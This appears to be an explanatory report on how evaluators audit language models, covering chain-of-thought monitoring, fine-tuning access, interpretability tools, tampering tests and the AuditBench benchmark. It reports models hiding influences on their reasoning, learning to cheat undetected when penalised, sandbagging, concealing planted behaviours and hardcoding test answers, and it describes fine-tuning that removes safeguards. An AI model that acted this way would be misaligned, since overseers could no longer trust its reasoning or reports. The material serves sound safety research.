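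Even the whole chain of thought shows only what the model wrote, and researchers call it faithful if it mentions the considerations that actually led to the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A chain that mentions no outside influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none. However, the test may understate how much a reader would catch on long tasks, because a model can answer such questions with little written reasoning. If it can't finish a task without writing out intermediate steps, more of its plan has to appear in the text.

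Both of those models are now old, but Järviniemi and colleagues' 2026 simulations of Claude Mythos 5's attacks also give reason for caution. Someone who read only the chain of thought could easily have concluded that the model really believed its targets were simulated, although its answers to direct questions suggested otherwise.

Training can make raw reasoning less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used chains of thought to catch a model cheating on coding tasks. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. An evaluator who receives raw reasoning also needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for what its reasoning contained. The reasoning doesn't show this, so the evaluator needs outside-the-box access or has to rely on what the developer says.

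In 2024, OpenAI gave a related reason for hiding the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model. It wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought, so it avoided training the chain to follow its content policies, and it didn't want to show customers the resulting text. It also cited competitive advantage. A chain of thought is much more useful for distillation than an answer alone. In a mathematics solution, for example, it shows the student model every step that led to the result, including the teacher's mistakes and how it corrected them.

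### Fine-tuning services

Prompting may fail to bring out an ability because the model refuses, misunderstands the task or deliberately underperforms. Fine-tuning can overcome all three by changing the model's weights to make its answers more like those in a set of examples. The customer uploads the examples as a file of prompts and desired answers, the company trains the model on its servers, and the customer can then send requests to the new version.

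Fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities best when it uses few examples. Ten solved chemistry problems can't contain the knowledge needed to solve a hundred different ones, so a model that solves the hundred after training on the ten must have had most of that knowledge already. With ten thousand examples, the model might have learned the chemistry from them, and the test would show what a determined user could build rather than what the original model knew.

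Fine-tuning on a few examples can greatly change a model's behavior. In work described by Stanford HAI in 2024, researchers fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples, for $0.20 on OpenAI's service, and the models became more willing to help with bombs and malware, which the examples didn't cover. In a later auditing game with sandbagging models, which deliberately underperform, training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance. If a model still fails after fine-tuning, the evaluator learns less than from a success, because the examples or training settings may have been poor.

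The commercial services accept small training sets too. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and sees improvements with 50 to 100, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. But their safety checks interfere with the evaluations that matter most. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon would have to upload examples of such help, and OpenAI's moderation system blocks files with too many examples that break its rules. After training, OpenAI also tests the new model in 13 categories, including violence and illicit advice, and blocks it if it fails too often in any category. OpenAI is therefore more likely to block a model if the evaluator has succeeded in bringing out a harmful ability. Microsoft's Azure service has used similar checks before and after training.

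Filters can also stop harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe, although the same file had worked with GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in it. This single report doesn't show how common such errors are. Filters matter less to an evaluator studying a hidden ability in mathematics, for example. To study dangerous abilities, evaluators need what Charnock and colleagues call unfiltered fine-tuning, which a company would have to arrange specially.

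OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also shut out those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. The service covers only the GPT-4.1 family, and GPT-4.1 shuts down on 14 January 2027. Google's fine-tuning instructions use a more recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as their example.

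Some fine-tuning tests are too demanding for most outsiders even without such restrictions. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. Their comments led OpenAI to change the final training process.

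### Helpful-only models

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by lending evaluators a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can then ask for harmful information directly, without collecting harmful examples, running a training job or getting past a filter. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave such a model to a panel of biology experts, who tried their own scenarios from start to finish and then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

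Testing a model with and without its safeguards shows what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards block. OpenAI let organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety make this comparison. As a hypothetical example, if the public version answered 2% of a set of dangerous questions and the unprotected version answered 80%, the model's safety would depend almost entirely on its safeguards. If both versions answered 2%, the model might lack the knowledge to answer the rest.

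A helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse requests, may still sandbag by giving wrong answers on purpose. Fine-tuning it on correct answers tests for sandbagging more directly. The evaluator also has to trust the developer's claim that the helpful-only model is otherwise the same as the one it plans to release, although different post-training can change a model's abilities as well as its refusals.

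For the developer, the main risk is misuse. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. By default, OpenAI gives assessors the version it intends to release. It provides helpful-only models only when a test requires them, under strict security measures.

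## What can researchers do with weights, activations and gradients?

Suppose a bank uses an open-weight language model to advise on loans. Each prompt gives an applicant's income, debts, job and nationality, and the model answers "approve" or "reject". A tester changes only the nationality and finds that the model approves 60% of applications from Canadians but 45% of otherwise identical ones from Chileans. (All figures about this bank are invented.) This black-box experiment shows that the nationality in the prompt affects the decision. White-box access lets a researcher find out where in the network this effect arises, and whether the model still reacts to nationality when the prompt leaves it out.

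A convenient measure of the decision is the difference between two logits:

$$s = z_{\text{approve}} - z_{\text{reject}}$$

If the model can give only these two answers and the temperature is 1, a score of 0.4 means a 60% chance of approval and a score of −0.2 means a 45% chance. The researcher has to explain the gap of 0.6 between the scores.

Most white-box methods work on the residual stream, a list of numbers that the network carries from layer to layer at each position in the text. The list is often several thousand numbers long, and each layer reads it and adds an amount to each number. In the formulas below, *h* is the residual stream at one layer and one position.

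"White-box" access covers several operations that a developer could allow separately. A researcher can read the activations, change them while the model runs, compute gradients, or train the weights. Computing gradients requires running the network backwards but doesn't change the model.

| Method | Reads activations | Changes activations | Trains the model's weights | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
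| Linear probe | Yes | No | No | Labelled examples |
| Steering | Yes, to build the vector | Yes | No | Contrasting texts |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | No | Two matched prompts |
| Gradient attribution | No | No | No | Gradients |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Only to test a feature | No | A second network, trained on many activations |
| Neuron analysis | Yes | Only to test a neuron | No | The weights, to see what each neuron adds |
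| Activation oracle | Yes | Only inside the oracle | Usually a copy of them | Questions and answers about activations |
| Before-and-after comparison | Yes, in both versions | Optional | No | Both versions of the model |
| Tampering tests | Some | Some | Some | A score for the behaviour of interest |

### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The researcher runs the model on, say, 1,000 applications, half from each nationality, saves *h* for each one and fits the weights *w* and offset *b* in

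$$P(\text{Chilean}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The probe then classifies applications that were not used to fit it. An accuracy of 99% means very little if the prompt states the nationality. But if the researcher removes the nationality and leaves the applicant's name, home town and previous bank, an accuracy of 85% would show that the model's activations carry information about nationality that the prompt did not state.

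That still doesn't show that the model uses the information to decide on the loan. A language model represents many things about its input that don't affect a given answer. The probe may also have picked up something correlated with nationality in the 1,000 examples, such as the length of the name. Its result is only a correlation until researchers change the signal it reads and see the output change too. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer about a newer method, asks for evidence that an internal representation plays a causal role and that the model uses the same representation in different contexts.

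Steering is the simplest way to make such a change. The researcher averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other to get a steering vector *v*, then adds some multiple *λ* of it while the model runs:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{Chilean}}-\bar h_{\text{Canadian}}\qquad\qquad h' = h+\lambda v$$

If each activation had three numbers instead of thousands, subtracting an average of (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) from one of (1.0, 0.5, 1.4) would give *v* = (−1.0, 0, 0.4). Adding half of *v* (*λ* = 0.5) to an activation of (1.6, 0.9, 1.1) gives (1.1, 0.9, 1.3). The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered numbers. If approvals on prompts that never mention nationality fall steadily as *λ* rises, the direction has a causal effect on the decision.

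However, a large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's answers, so the researcher should compare the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length. Adding a vector shows only that a direction can affect the decision, and the bank wants to know whether it normally does. To test that, the researcher can remove whatever amount of *v* the activation already contains and see whether the gap between the groups shrinks.

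Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used both steps to look for gender bias in credit scoring. They gave four open-weight models 1,000 applicant profiles from a German dataset and measured the probability that each model would call the applicant a bad risk. They built the gender vector from sentences unrelated to credit, weighting each sentence by how strongly the model associated it with one gender. During the audit they removed each profile's existing gender component, added *v* at eleven strengths from −1 to 1, and fitted a straight line. Its slope estimates the directional derivative

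$$S = \nabla_h f \cdot v$$

where *f* is the model's output, so *S* measures how fast the output changes as the activations move in the gender direction.

For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing "male" with "female" in the prompt lowered the bad-risk probability by only 0.7 percentage points, but steering estimated a drop of 5.1 points. To check which was closer, Cyberey and colleagues ran another black-box test that used first names instead of the gender label. With the names most exclusive to one sex, the gap was 4.3 points. Steering therefore pointed to a real bias that the obvious black-box test missed, though a tester who thought to use names could have found it without the weights. The gap fell to 1.3 points when the researchers also included somewhat less exclusive names, so the steering estimate seems to describe an extreme case better than a typical applicant.

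The size of a steering estimate also depends on the texts used to build the vector. In a mock trial with Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, a race vector built from samples of dialect gave a sensitivity of 19.7 points on convictions, while one built from a different dataset gave 4.6. Cyberey and colleagues attribute the difference to the layers they chose and the way they scaled the vectors. When the prompt explicitly stated the speaker's race, Saul-7B convicted Black speakers 14.7 points less often than white ones, the opposite of what both vectors implied. An auditor could treat the steering result as a reason to investigate further, but comparing the number with a legal threshold would be risky.

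Steering had few side effects in the credit task. Cyberey and colleagues measured how much other facts, such as credit history and savings, contributed to the decision. Steering changed these contributions by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding names to the prompt changed them by up to 0.07.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests particular places in the network. The researcher runs the model on the Canadian application and saves all the activations, then runs it on the Chilean one but replaces the activation at a single layer and position with the saved one. The share of the gap that this restores is

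$$R=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{Chilean}}}{s_{\text{Canadian}}-s_{\text{Chilean}}}$$

Suppose that swapping the activation at the nationality word in layer 10 of the bank's model raises the score from −0.2 to 0.28, which restores 80% of the gap. In layer 25, the same swap restores only 5%, but a swap at the last word of the prompt restores 90%. The model must have moved the relevant information between these layers from the nationality word to the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer. The researcher can then patch individual attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information, to find which ones moved it. Vig and colleagues used this approach in 2020 to trace gender bias through the heads and neurons of earlier language models.

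The two prompts have to match closely. If one nationality takes two tokens and the other takes one, every later position shifts and the swap puts numbers in the wrong positions. A network may also have several routes to the same answer. Blocking one may change little because another makes up for it, so a low *R* is weaker evidence than a high one. The result also holds only for the prompts in the experiment. The model might handle nationality differently in an application from a student or a pensioner.

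Cost is another difficulty. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 300 tokens has 9,600 places to patch, and each needs its own run. Gradients provide a much cheaper estimate. If *h*ᴬ and *h*ᴮ are the activations at one place in the Canadian and Chilean runs, then

$$s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{Chilean}}\;\approx\;(h^{A}-h^{B})\cdot\nabla_{h}\,s$$

with the gradient taken in the Chilean run. One backward pass gives the gradient at every place, so the researcher can estimate all 9,600 effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, then check the largest by real patching.

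### What gradients measure

Gradient attribution applies the same idea to the input. The gradient of *s* with respect to the numbers that represent a token shows how sensitive the decision is to small changes in those numbers. Adding up the sizes of the gradients for all the tokens about one item, such as income, debts or nationality, gives that item a score. For the bank, the scores might be 0.9 for debts, 0.7 for income, 0.4 for nationality and 0.05 for the applicant's job.

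A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can miss important causes. For example, a model might raise an applicant's score as income increases up to £50,000, but no further. For someone who earns £90,000, the gradient is zero because a small change in income doesn't affect the score, even though the high income may be the reason for the approval. Patching in activations from a low-income applicant would reveal the effect.

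Gradients still did better than several more elaborate methods in a benchmark where the true answer was known. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decided whether to buy a car described by ten facts, including its colour and horsepower, but the rule used only one to four of them. The researchers then examined what determined the importance score each method gave a fact.

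Relevance patching, which refines the gradient by changing how the backward pass treats some parts of the network, produced the best scores. Whether the hidden rule used a fact accounted for 56% of the variation in these scores, beyond what the fact's name and value explained. The figure was 19% for plain gradients and 2% for the logit lens, which multiplies activations from a middle layer by the model's final matrix to see which words they make more likely. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored, whether or not the rule used it.

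In the bank's model, the logit lens might show "Chile" in the middle layers for every Chilean applicant. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that this would be weak evidence that nationality affected the decision. Their models were small and followed artificial rules, so the exact percentages may not apply to a large commercial model. But the clearly labelled facts and simple rules favoured the tools, and most of them still detected what the model represented rather than what it used.

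### Features and single neurons

The methods so far require researchers to choose a concept to test for, such as nationality. To look for concepts that nobody thought to test, researchers want to split activations into units with readable meanings. Neurons are the obvious candidates. In a language model, a neuron is a unit inside a multi-layer perceptron that computes one number *a* from the residual stream, then adds *a* times a fixed list of weights *u* back to the stream.

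Researchers largely gave up on single neurons because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one well-known case, the same neuron in an image model reacted to pictures of cats' faces and of car bonnets. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this. They are small networks, separate from the model under study, that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list:

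$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e)\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d\qquad L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first part of the loss *L* penalises differences between the reconstruction *ĥ* and the original, and the second penalises using many features at once. Anthropic's researchers first tried this on a one-layer model and in 2024 applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They described the work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series.

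For a Chilean applicant, a sparse autoencoder might return features for South America, Spanish names and missed payments. A person or another language model has to name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and the name can be wrong or too narrow. The reconstruction also leaves out part of the original activation, which could contain what matters. A feature is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test by switching the feature off or replacing it, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. In the *Pando* test, scores from sparse autoencoder features did no better than chance at identifying which facts were in the hidden rule. Zhong and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma 2, which may have worked less well on fine-tuned copies.

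In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks they misread it. According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to do unrelated jobs has usually expanded from one job to a neighbouring one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

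Anthropic researchers reached a similar view in November by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper), which connects two inputs that otherwise look unrelated. The researchers read these outputs with the J-lens, which translates internal vectors into words and comes from a July 2026 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

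If single neurons are readable, a researcher can start work as soon as the weights are available, without training a second network first. For the bank, an AI agent could list the neurons that respond to nationality and compute which of them push the score towards "reject". Switching those neurons off would test whether they have that effect. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If switching off one nationality neuron changes no decisions, the model may still use nationality through other neurons.

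It is less clear how many neurons a researcher would need to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues set the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero in part of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is an easy test for a neuron that responds to, say, Colorado.

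inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first experiment on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 38% in the smallest to 22% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needed for each token was about twenty times as high. Readable neurons would therefore make each step of an investigation easier, but the number of steps would still grow with the model.

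### Asking another model to read the activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The researcher saves activations from the original model and writes the oracle a prompt with a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at one placeholder:

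$$h' = h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The bars mean the length of a vector, so the formula scales the added activation to the same length as the oracle's own. Training used about a million examples of three types: questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the activations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

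The bank's researcher could save the activations at the end of a Chilean application and ask the oracle, "Why is this applicant a poor risk?" The answer might be, "The applicant is a foreign national with a short credit history." Such answers are far easier to use than a table of feature activations, and the researcher can ask open-ended questions. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, models had been trained to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

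The reply sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed, because their training had not taught them to express uncertainty. An oracle may also reconstruct the applicant's text from the activations and work out its own answer from that. Its explanation would then be sensible, but anyone could have reached it by reading the application, and it would not show how the original model decided.

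Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced these problems with better training data and activations from several layers, though they say that oracles still hallucinate frequently. A simple check is to ask the same question ten times and keep only answers that recur. In another secret-word test, the oracle's accuracy rose from 47% to 94% when Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that appeared in at least eight of ten samples, but only 19% of the cases passed this filter.

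Yes-or-no questions need particular care because oracles built on Qwen models tended to answer "no" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle scored 50%, the same as guessing. But the gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" distinguished flattery from its absence well, with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the bank's researcher asked "Does nationality affect this decision?" and read only the word "no", they would learn almost nothing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuning an oracle can leave it unable to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them.

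A probe is a better tool than an oracle when the question is narrow and labelled examples exist. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles specifically for several narrow tasks, and the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. They recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. Researchers still need to confirm an oracle's answers with an intervention, because the oracle gives no access to the mechanism behind its reply.

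### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the bank had fine-tuned a general-purpose model on its own past decisions, it would want to know whether the bias came from that training. The researcher can give both versions the same prompt and subtract the activations:

$$\Delta h(x)=h_{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Most of what the two versions have in common cancels out, including much of what they represent about the prompt. Researchers can then apply any of the methods above to the difference. A probe or steering vector might show that both versions represent nationality equally well but that it affects the score only in the tuned version. In that case, training on the bank's data led the model to use information it already represented.

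Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to their oracle for models they fine-tuned on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle could identify the subject of the training, for example risky finance, even when the prompt was unrelated. It did about as well as an earlier method that needed separate tuning for each task. However, neither method usually showed that the advice was bad, which would have earned a higher score. Most of the tuned models behaved normally outside their subject, so there may have been little more to find.

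In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models neuron by neuron and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the researchers had trained into open-weight models.

These experiments are easier than most real cases because the researchers changed one behaviour at a time. A company's full post-training changes thousands of things at once, and the difference between versions contains all of them. The method also needs the earlier version, which outsiders don't have for models such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. A team that fine-tunes such a model can still compare its own copy with the released one.

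### Testing the worst case by tampering

Suppose the bank then trains its model until changing the nationality no longer affects the decisions. The training may have removed the model's reliance on nationality, or only suppressed it on prompts like those in the training set. Testing more prompts can't settle which happened, because the model might still rely on nationality in response to a prompt nobody has tried.

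A tampering test alters a model's activations or weights directly, which puts the model under more stress than any prompt could. The researcher might train a copy of the bank's model for a few steps on general text unrelated to loans. If the gap between Canadians and Chileans comes back, the model had kept the bias, since the new text couldn't have taught it.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how well this approach predicts which capabilities prompts can bring out. They used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 versions. They then measured each version's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge before and after eleven attacks. Five attacks changed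 only the input, and the other six changed the activations or the weights, in some cases by fine-tuning on a small number of texts.

The original model scored 70%, and one of the best unlearning methods lowered this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The strongest of the five input attacks raised the score only to 28%, so the method would have looked effective in a black-box test, but the strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%. All the methods that left the model generally useful failed in a similar way within 16 steps of fine-tuning, so most of the knowledge was still in the model. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons and used a test of cybersecurity knowledge, and they reached the same conclusion about most of the unlearning methods they examined.

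On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two types of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much as the best input attack. UK AISI contributed further input attacks that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 versions. The versions most affected by some milder forms of tampering, such as fine-tuning on unrelated text, tended to be the most vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to a statistical model raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case input attacks from 0.77 to 0.83.

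Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate in nearly every case, but this is not guaranteed to hold. The worst possible prompt could still be more effective than any prompt or tampering that Che and colleagues tried. The 65 versions were also closely related, since they all came from one small model and most were checkpoints of the same eight training runs. A similar experiment used nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning was again generally stronger than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether the results of one predicted the results of the other.

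The importance of a tampering result depends on who can alter the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so the 66% describes a risk from the day of release. Customers who can only send prompts to a company's server may achieve something closer to the 28%. In that case, the 66% shows how much the company is relying on nobody finding a better prompt or stealing the weights.

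## Do auditors who can look inside a model find more?

The tampering experiments show that changing a model's weights can bring out knowledge that prompts miss. An auditor may still gain little from such a method, because audits have deadlines, the auditor doesn't know in advance what is wrong with the model, and a tool's output can be misleading. To find out whether deeper access leads to more discoveries, researchers need to compare auditors with different levels of access on a model whose flaw the researchers already know. They usually use a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a particular flaw.

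### Could the auditor have just asked?

An auditor who uses an activation tool to discover that the bank's loan model relies on nationality may not have needed the tool. If the model would have answered "no, because the applicant is Chilean" when asked for a reason, a chat window would have been enough. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they designed their 720 small models with hidden decision rules to control for it. A third of the models learned to explain each decision with the true rule, a third learned to explain it with a false rule built from facts that played no part in the decision, and the rest learned no explanations.

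For each model, an AI agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 more. GPT-5.1 wrote a likely rule and GPT-4.1 applied it. Some agents saw only the ten inputs and decisions. Others also saw either the output of one interpretability tool on the same inputs or the model's own explanation. The researchers obtained the explanation by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

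| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | Model learned no explanations | Model learned true explanations | Model learned false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

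When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points and the other tools gave no reliable improvement. When explanations were true, asking the model worked better than any tool. Relevance patching still added about 6 points for an agent that had not asked. No agent in this comparison had both the explanation and the gradients, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradients would add anything to a true explanation.

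Gradients helped the agent more in working out which facts mattered than in predicting decisions. When the model gave no explanations, relevance patching raised the agent's score for naming the right facts from 62 to 78 out of 100. Much of this advantage disappeared in prediction because the agent also had to guess thresholds, such as how much horsepower was enough. Predictions improved most, by about 10 points, when the agent saw only three decisions, and the gain shrank as it saw more. Gradients partly substituted for querying the model more, which is usually easy.

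Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let *Y* be the decision to predict, *X* the new input, *D* the decisions already seen, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the tool's output. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0\;\le\;\mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}(D,V)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The quantity *I*, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the tool reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has everything else. The unit is the nat, and a yes-or-no decision that is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has 0.69 nats of uncertainty. If the tool supplies 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already settles every decision, *I* is zero and no tool can improve on it.

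The limit holds because a tool can improve a prediction only by changing the probability that the predictor gives to "yes", and the gain in accuracy can't exceed the size of that change. By Pinsker's inequality, a large change in probability requires a lot of information. Averaging over all inputs then gives the formula.

The limit applies to an ideal auditor. A tool may help a real auditor by more than the limit just by restating more clearly something the auditor should have worked out from the decisions. The lower bound of zero assumes that the auditor ignores a useless tool, but real auditors sometimes follow one and do worse.

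### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. These include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. The researchers trained each behaviour into four copies of the model, for 56 in total. Two copies learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. All 56 then had either weaker or stronger training against admitting the behaviour.

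The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target model and set its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each target model 16 times with each configuration.

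| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated multi-turn auditor | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
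| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. In user sampling, the model writes what the user would say next, and in text completion, it continues a piece of raw text with no chat format. A model that has learned to hide something in its role as an assistant may reveal it in these other roles. For example, one planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When writing user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent something to investigate. With this tool and a helper, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the white-box tools helped.

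The agent also tried five white-box tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering vector. Among models with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but left it at about 34% for those trained on conversations. Among models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

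Those last differences are small. Each overall figure comes from 896 runs, but the runs cover only 14 behaviours, and runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. Text completion's 22-point lead is more convincing, though most of it comes from models trained on documents. With text completion, the agent succeeded on those models in more than 80% of runs, perhaps because continuing a document is close to what the models did in training. The models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training were the hardest to audit. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

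The scoring was lenient for every tool. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and it lost no points for nine wrong guesses out of ten. An auditor of a real product would have to check all ten guesses, and the product might have nothing wrong with it.

### Why good evidence can go to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using a quick test in which a judge model read a tool's output and decided whether it contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

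The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway. The helper model fixed this by generating many varied prompts in one call, so the agent didn't have to write them itself.

Other tools led the agent away from searches that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often gave false confessions of misalignment, and the agent spent its time on them. In runs where the agent read Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model only about a third as often as in runs without them. In half of the runs with transcripts, it spent its questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised when working alone.

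The agent also sometimes saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent then asked only general questions about puzzles and code. The agent misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent reported that the model was flattering the user.

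A white-box tool helps when its output suggests a specific question. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs using chat alone. Sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle. Prefilling and text completion with a helper reached 15, so even here the agent didn't need the activations.

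### Can outsiders use the winning tools?

AuditBench classifies prefilling, user sampling and text completion as black-box because they use only the model's text input and output. But they require control over the exact text that reaches the model, including the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Anyone running an open-weight model has this control, which customers of a closed model often lack.

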